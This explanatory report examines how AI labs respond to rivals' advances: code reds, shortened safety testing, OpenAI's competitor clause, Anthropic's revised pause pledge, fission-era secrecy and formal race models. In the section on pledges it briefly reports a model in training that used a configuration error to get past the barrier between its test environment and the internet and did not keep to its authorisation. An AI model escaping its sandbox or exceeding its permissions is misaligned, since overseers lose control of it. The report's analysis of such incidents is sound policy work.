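The heads of OpenAI and xAI had supported Amodei's call. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily, another state newspaper, described this as a coordinated response to Chinese competition. China Daily said the companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested.

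In the passage Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American labs lead by seven months, they can delay by up to seven months before Chinese labs pass them. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, to leave more time for safety.

Beijing can read the same plan as a way to keep China behind. If American labs pause for three months, their lead shrinks from seven months to four. But if the chip restrictions set Chinese labs back by three months over the same period, the lead returns to seven, and China has in effect matched the American pause without agreeing to it.

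A company that cared only about its lead could have made much the same proposal, so Beijing couldn't tell from the essay which motive was behind it. Amodei had supported chip restrictions for years, which made it easier to be suspicious. Four days before the essay, US security agencies had also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA's *News & Highlights*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

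But Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, and a slowdown would delay Anthropic's own products. Some Chinese authorities share his fears, though Beijing can still doubt that an American company should decide who slows down. The country's standards agency and internet regulator have warned that AI could escape human control, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to manage its risks. China Daily itself wanted China and the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

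Some people at Chinese labs have the same doubt. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. The post went viral, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026). Liu expected AI to program as well as he could within a year and was unhappy about it, but he kept working because other companies would carry on if he stopped. Amodei gives much the same reason for not slowing down by more than the length of the American lead.

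## How AI labs respond to a rival lab's advance

A lab that sees a competitor pull ahead can mostly change only its own staffing, products, prices and rules, while a government can threaten a foreign lab with sanctions or cut off its chip supply. Since 2022, labs have responded in roughly six ways.

| Response | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moving staff | Google reassigned teams after OpenAI released ChatGPT | December 2022 |
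| Cutting prices | Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent after DeepSeek undercut the Chinese market | May 2024 |
| Copying the method | Meta assembled a team to analyse DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 |
| Restricting access | Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude | 2025 |
| Releasing early | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about three weeks after Google's Gemini 3 | December 2025 |
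| Slowing down | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | August 2026 |

A rival's advance clearly explains only some of these responses. Anthropic gave national security as its reason for barring Chinese-controlled companies, though the rule also makes distillation harder. OpenAI paused training because of what its own models had done. No major lab seems to have slowed down because a competitor pulled ahead.

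It is also hard to tell whether one lab has copied another. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, reports that Meta began assembling a team immediately after DeepSeek's R1 came out. Meta's next model, Llama 4, used a "mixture of experts", a design that saves computing power by running only part of the model for each word. DeepSeek's models also used this design, but Google researchers had published it years earlier, so Meta may not have needed DeepSeek's example.

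### The code reds at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. The New York Times learned of this from internal memos and a recording. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, upended the work of several groups. The company reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference it expected to hold in May.

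ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, joined several meetings about how to catch up with ChatGPT. Executives feared for Google's search engine, which had not faced a serious threat in decades. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users. Google also planned to launch more than 20 AI products in 2023.

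Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, almost 16 weeks after ChatGPT came out. Google could move that fast because it had already built LaMDA, the language model behind Bard. It had been cautious about releasing LaMDA, and the code red mainly made it more willing to do so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff on 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to Android Authority, he wanted it to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer more kinds of question. Android Authority adds that Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT in active users. The AI Track's *Sam Altman Declares “Code Red”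 as OpenAI Confronts Rising Pressure* says he also started daily calls for the teams responsible and encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to those teams.

To free up staff for this, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Altman described these projects as delayed, not scrapped. In public, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote only about making the product more capable and expanding access to it.

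According to Goldman (2025), Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the code red. That is far too little time to train such a model, so OpenAI must already have had it nearly ready, and the code red could at most have brought the release forward.

Both companies worried as much about losing users as about a rival's technical lead. Their first responses drew on models they already had, so a quick release after a rival's success reveals little about how fast the lab can make progress. The leaked memos are good evidence of what managers asked for, but weaker evidence of how much their staff's work changed.

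### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Altman called it impressive for its price and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model and its first that people could use in ChatGPT without paying. On 6 February OpenAI began showing users a fuller account of how o3-mini reached its answers.

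The release date is poor evidence of a response to R1. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and said it would come out around the end of January. The other two changes are better evidence, because R1 was free to use and displayed its whole chain of reasoning. OpenAI still kept the raw reasoning private. Showing more of the reasoning pleased users who had seen R1's but also gave competitors more to copy, and American labs have since gone back to guarding it closely.

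### Whether rivalry shortens safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers before release. The company had given testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automated tests can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2023. But human testers often find dangers by trying things that nobody has written a test for, which takes time. The report documents a large cut in the time some testers had, but not which dangers they missed as a result.

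OpenAI made automated testing part of its formal safety policy the same month. The Decoder explains that the company wanted tests that could keep pace with rapid development, because it now often updated models without fully retraining them. It kept in-depth reviews alongside the automated tests. OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, making them voluntary (Fortune, 2025). Competition did not necessarily cause this reduction, since OpenAI could have decided that persuasion was a less serious danger than the others on its list.

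In October 2024, Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, for a reason unrelated to rivals. In its online record of such changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It concluded that the three-month deadline had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, so the longer interval may have improved the tests.

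Google moved trust and safety staff to product work in 2022, which left them less time for their usual job, but the leaked memos don't show that anyone skipped a particular check. OpenAI's shorter testing times are therefore the strongest evidence that labs have been less careful about safety. Rivalry is a likely cause, because OpenAI and its competitors were all releasing models faster. But its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes, such as better testing software and the growing number of small updates.

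OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra in August 2026 suggests the opposite. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, as saying staff whose work fell short of the new security rules would have to wait "as long as it takes".

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Some labs have written their rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

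- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a strict safeguard does little good if anyone it stops can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's filters block 95 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that blocks 40. OpenAI could lower its figure to 50 and still block more than the rival. Whether this raises the overall risk depends on how many of the people OpenAI used to refuse would have gone to the rival. Skilled criminals probably would have, but many less determined people might have given up.

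The clause therefore lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can lower its own safeguards, but that limit drops if the rival's safeguards get worse. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's analysis from the same period, argues that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The critic also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what to do about a model at the Critical level, which Astra reached 16 months later.

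On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that much of the document dated from 2023 and that its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. Two weeks later OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It doesn't seem to have published a replacement, so the competitor clause is probably still in force, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have used it.

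### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic once made a stricter promise that did not depend on what other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. In its new policy, the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor notes that the head of Google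 DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about one company slowing down without regulation.

Anthropic says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because it expected competitors to force the choice on it later. At the time, it had no example of a pause backfiring.

The new policy includes an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains these commitments:

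| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
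| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no specific promise for the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where it hasn't promised to. Its promise to delay while in the lead may rarely apply, because labs keep their best models in-house for months and Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It concedes that it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

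The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic defines double speed as making progress in one year that would otherwise take two. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, two years' progress makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. The July revision adds that the threshold hasn't been crossed if progress stays constant only because AI's help offsets a slowdown elsewhere. So a lab could depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the first two promises.

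Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February but has not restored the old commitment. The April revision made it clearer that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, which Anthropic said had always been true.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the think tank GovAI say they disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, because Anthropic had also promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals. But these rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself, and the researchers worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

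In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now decide for itself whether its arguments are reasonable. He still prefers an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release.

A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the lab, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that harm. This weakens the argument its defenders can make, that the promise was never absolute because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

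### Pledges to slow down, and what followed

OpenAI's safety measures of August 2026 paused its training for more than two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. This overhead is a real disadvantage for a company that competes on how much it can train.

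OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company also had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He cited competition as a reason to improve safety quickly, whereas Anthropic had cited it in February as a reason not to promise a pause.

Amodei's September essay on pacing proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Neither man promised to stop training or hold back a release while rivals continued.

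OpenAI then did both, though it had a more immediate reason. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get round the barrier between its test environment and the internet. ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

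In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow its releases. It has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although few customers could use it at first. By late November Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2. Anthropic's releases didn't break its pledge, because Amodei hadn't promised to unilaterally stop releasing models, but the company hadn't yet withheld a release because of the pledge.

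OpenAI's decision shows that a leading lab will sometimes hold back a model when competitors won't. It is weaker evidence that a lab would give up a lead for safety, because OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. A model that ignores its limits is a bad product, and regulators and senators were already looking into OpenAI's earlier incidents. OpenAI also still had the original Astra to sell. A harder test would be whether a lab would hold back a model that behaved well, would sell well and was dangerous mainly because people could misuse it.

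### Liu Shengyu's reason to keep working

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral in September 2026, described the same pressure as an individual employee. He writes kernels, the small programs that make AI calculations run fast on a chip. To stay employed once AI can do this as well as he can, he expects to become something like a "mecha pilot" who directs AI agents.

In a passage Zhang translates, the writer explains why he doesn't stop. He says that even if he sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still end his career. When everyone is so intent on destroying themselves, he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

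This argument is stronger for Liu than for a large lab. DeepSeek could replace one engineer, and losing him would hardly affect when AI learns to write kernels. If one of the two or three leading labs stopped, the best available models could be noticeably weaker for months, and competitors who learn from its models would slow down too. Anthropic's version of the argument therefore requires the extra claim that the remaining leaders would be more dangerous.

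Liu makes a similar claim with the roles reversed. He thinks AI could lead either to shared abundance or to a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He chose DeepSeek because it gives its models away. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably sees it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against China.

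Each side has a reason other than profit to keep going. Anthropic's leaders fear what would happen if China's government led in AI, and Liu fears what would happen if Anthropic did. If both are sincere, evidence that the race is dangerous may not slow either of them, because each thinks losing would be worse.

Liu was speaking for himself, and as of 18 September DeepSeek had neither endorsed his post nor asked him to remove it. According to iNews24, a South Korean news site, the post had more than 100,000 views in two days, and Liu then wrote that he had only given a personal view and hadn't set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was. Most comments on Chinese technology forums supported him. Zhang concludes that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to see them as motivated only by hostility to China, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

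## How openness and publication norms change the response

When a lab gives its models away, as DeepSeek does, its competitors can use them too. When a lab publishes its work, it may tell rivals that something is possible, how to do it, and how far along the lab is. Rivals use these facts for different decisions.

Learning that something is possible helps a rival decide whether to try. Once the German physicists at Farm Hall were convinced that the American atomic bomb was real, they began discussing how it had been built. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* similarly predicts that if a country shows off an AGI, its rivals will know that AGI is feasible and start racing to build their own.

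Knowing how a rival achieved a capability jump reduces the resources needed to reproduce it. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for improving its models and enough chips to test two. If a competitor's paper shows which one works, the lab can skip the other nine. Labs that were too small to search for the method themselves can also try it.

Learning about a rival's progress affects how fast an observer moves and what risks it takes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

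A publication can reveal that a capability exists without revealing how it was achieved. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed that an AI system could solve such a problem, but not how OpenAI had trained it. But readers can often work out more than the author meant to tell them. In August 1945 the US government published an official report on the atomic bomb that left out the most sensitive details. According to Physics Today (2012), William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania based seminars on the report that autumn, and used their own knowledge to extrapolate from it into sensitive subjects. By early 1946 they had compiled a book.

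### The plan to withhold fission papers

Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reacting atom releases particles that set off more atoms. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

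News that uranium atoms could split reached the United States in January 1939. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how the physicist Niels Bohr protected Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch's claim to have explained the discovery first. Scientists cared a great deal about such claims, so any plan for secrecy had to allow for them.

By then Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

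On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. He explained that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible if a splitting uranium atom released more than one neutron. He added that he might send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that uranium did release neutrons.

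The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated that each atom released about two neutrons. They submitted their papers to a journal the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, but asked it to delay publication. When Fermi heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, which would determine whether a chain reaction could keep going. He also thought the French would have to cooperate eventually, because the Americans could read French results without publishing their own.

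Szilard and his friends then worked out a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals to prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its work.

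Joliot's team refused to join the pact to withhold publication. It expected nuclear power long before a nuclear bomb, and it needed to publish first to raise money for that work. It also thought privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as the French knew, the idea came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart suggests they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

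In April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons, and the plan collapsed. Within days the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

The French decision was reasonable given what the French knew. A lab that keeps quiet while others publish loses credit and funding without protecting any secret. A secrecy pact therefore works only if each member trusts all the others to keep it, and one refusal can be enough to end it. The danger also seemed remote. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

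American physicists began to censor themselves more thoroughly in 1940, once there was a war in Europe. They withheld Fermi's finding that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work. They also withheld Princeton physicist Louis Turner's idea that a reactor could make a new element, plutonium, for use in bombs. Turner had already written his paper when he asked Szilard whether to hold it back. When researchers in California discovered plutonium that December, they submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war (Inference, 2021). Szilard had proposed much the same arrangement in 1939.

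The American silence about carbon may have affected the German nuclear project. The physicist Walther Bothe got a result that made graphite, a form of carbon, look useless for a reactor, so the Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. An American paper could have exposed his mistake. The mistake probably delayed the Germans, although their project was so small that they were very unlikely to build a bomb before the war ended, even without the delay.

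### What Flerov concluded from the silence

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov took the same silence as a sign that the Americans might have something to hide. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published a letter in the *Physical Review* reporting that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to set it off. JF Ptak Science Books describes the letter as being of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists.

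Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Missing papers are evidence only if they would otherwise have appeared. Suppose, for illustration, that Flerov had a 90 per cent chance of finding no replies to his letter if the Americans had a secret project and a 30 per cent chance if they didn't, since the war had drawn many physicists into other work. Finding none would then triple the odds that such a project existed. The disappearance of so many famous names was stronger evidence, because other physicists might have ignored his letter.

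Flerov was right, but his letter probably wasn't decisive. Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, and Stalin's government had their reports when it ordered work on uranium to resume in September 1942.

The Americans had kept their methods secret, but Flerov could tell they were hiding something because fission research had been published openly until recently. An observer could look for a similar drop in publications by AI researchers, but labs also stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons. Once most labs delay their papers, one lab's silence is weak evidence of a capability jump.

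### A race in which both teams know the score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race in which it can be dangerous for everyone to know how far ahead a rival is.

In the version with two teams, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the higher score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

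Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to the other team is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose both teams know that one of them leads by Δ, and that the leader chooses safety *s*. If the laggard accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − Δ. It will undercut the leader if

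*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford safety of only Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.3, which would be worth nearly 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for accepting defeat. At 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by undercutting.

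The laggard's choice of safety level keeps the leader from being more careful. In the equilibrium that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for this case, the laggard sets its safety at 0.2, which ties the scores, and the leader wins ties in the model. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose to a team with an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

In this model a narrow lead is very dangerous when everyone knows about it, and a wide one is safe. To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a higher µ makes capability matter more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

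| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

According to the paper's summary, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. But in the first row, it falls from 56 to 42 per cent when teams that know their own capability also learn their rival's. At enmity 0.5, sharing this information makes the race safer until µ reaches about 1.7, and more dangerous after that.

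This happens because what teams know about capability affects which of them take large risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even strong teams take large risks if they are closely matched. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched.

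The case where teams don't know even their own capability is less relevant now. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs have benchmarks and years of training results, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns.

The model also makes strong assumptions. The teams race once, can't make agreements, and dislike losing to the same degree. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and safety work always slows a team down. That last assumption is doubtful for some AI safety work, since customers also want an AI system that follows instructions. Nobody can measure a real lab's capability or enmity on the model's scales, so the 60 per cent figure is not a forecast for any real race.

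### When the leader can still lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, because the better research team sometimes finishes second. If the teams' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team's chance of winning is

P(team 1 wins) = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the enmity. The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a better score leads to victory. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a team wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

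When *m* is low, a laggard has less reason to drop its precautions, because doing so only slightly improves its chance of winning. The leader is also less afraid of being undercut. Both effects are strongest when the teams know they are close, because that is when cutting corners would otherwise help most. Public information can then make the race safer, since it also lets the teams see when they are so far apart that racing is pointless.

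In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. With the same enmity and µ, the earlier formulas, which exclude luck, give a risk of about 49 per cent for both public and private information. So even in a completely decisive race, public information adds almost no risk in this example, though it would add more with a higher µ.

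In the model, openness therefore works better while a technology is early and uncertain, and secrecy near the end of a close race between hostile rivals. But the participants may not know which stage they are in. AI labs overtake one another every few months, which suggests that a small lead is not yet very decisive. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, a small lead could become far more decisive, and habits of openness that had been safe could suddenly become dangerous.

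Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Soviet missiles and satellites. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles to discourage the Americans, but nobody could check his claims, so the United States feared it was behind and built more missiles. Sputnik was a real and public achievement by a close rival, and it set off the space race. These cases fit the argument but don't test it very well, because the model predicts how carefully a state will develop a technology, and the United States responded to the missile gap mainly by building more of a weapon it already knew how to make.

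*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a related model to show that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Publishing a method could allow it to catch up. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, a leader instead trades some of its technical discoveries for the laggard's agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology. A leader that has already published everything has less to offer in such a deal.

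### Whether ambiguity is worse

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on where the main danger lies. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals' systems can do. A government that can't distinguish a defensive project from an offensive one may assume it is offensive and respond in a way that frightens its rival. Kreps therefore argues that a faster race could be safer if rivals can follow one another's progress.

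Her argument depends mostly on the assumption that the main governments and companies can see signs of a lab's progress, such as published test results and the amount of computing it uses, though not its designs or training data. Without these signs, a faster race would give officials less time to correct a mistake. She also concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

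Kreps adds that AGI could help leaders avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction. This is much more speculative, because a government would have to trust the simulation, and its rival might be using a different one that predicts something else.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is the problem, because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States in any case, since American labs aren't ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work.

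The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is closer to Kreps's view. It warns that as American labs become more closed, other governments, including American allies, will find it harder to tell how near anyone is to AGI. They would then have to act on guesses about a rival's lead.

The race models and Kreps can both be right, because they concern different disasters. In the models, a team builds something unsafe because it knows its rival is close. Kreps fears a war or crisis that begins because a government misjudges its rival. A published test score could therefore make an accident more likely and a war less likely. A government that worries more about war should favour openness about capabilities, and one that worries more about accidents should be warier of it when the race is close. The disagreement is only about revealing capabilities, since governments can judge one another's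 progress without sharing training methods.

### How publishing affects the lead itself

In both race models, information changes what the teams know but not what they can do. When a real lab publishes a method, it also makes its rivals more capable. In the earlier example with enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can maintain safety of 0.8. If it publishes a method that lets the laggard close half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

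The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the first model, made a similar argument without equations in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argues that if every lab has the same algorithms and code, labs will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader in such a close race can't easily pause. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to install once the rest of the system works. A pause that long would use up nearly all of the lead that most estimates give American labs over Chinese ones.

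Bostrom doesn't conclude that labs should keep everything secret. He thinks openness has different effects depending on what a lab shares:

- Sharing safety techniques is good, as long as it doesn't give away too much else.
- Being open about goals and plans can build trust and make rivals less afraid of losing.
- Being open about capabilities helps society prepare, but it may intensify the race. It also shows governments when to take control of a project.
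- Sharing algorithms and code spreads the benefits of AI, but it makes the race closer.

Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably fear a few people gaining the power to create AGI and decide its values. OpenAI's founders gave this fear as a reason for openness when they started the company in 2015. Openness may also help outsiders notice dangers that a lab's staff overlook, because people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its performance.

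Openness also favours whoever has the most chips. If DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the computing power, an American lab with many times more chips can use it on a much larger scale. Publishing may therefore help Chinese labs catch up less than one would expect from the number of methods they share.

A lab could try to get the benefits of openness early and become secretive later, when secrecy matters more. But Bostrom points out that if a lab can close at any time, its openness today does not guarantee that it will share the most valuable results.

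### How AI labs became less open

When Bostrom was writing, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Papers made their reputations and helped them find jobs, so labs that wanted the best researchers had to let them publish.

OpenAI departed from this custom in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the largest one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

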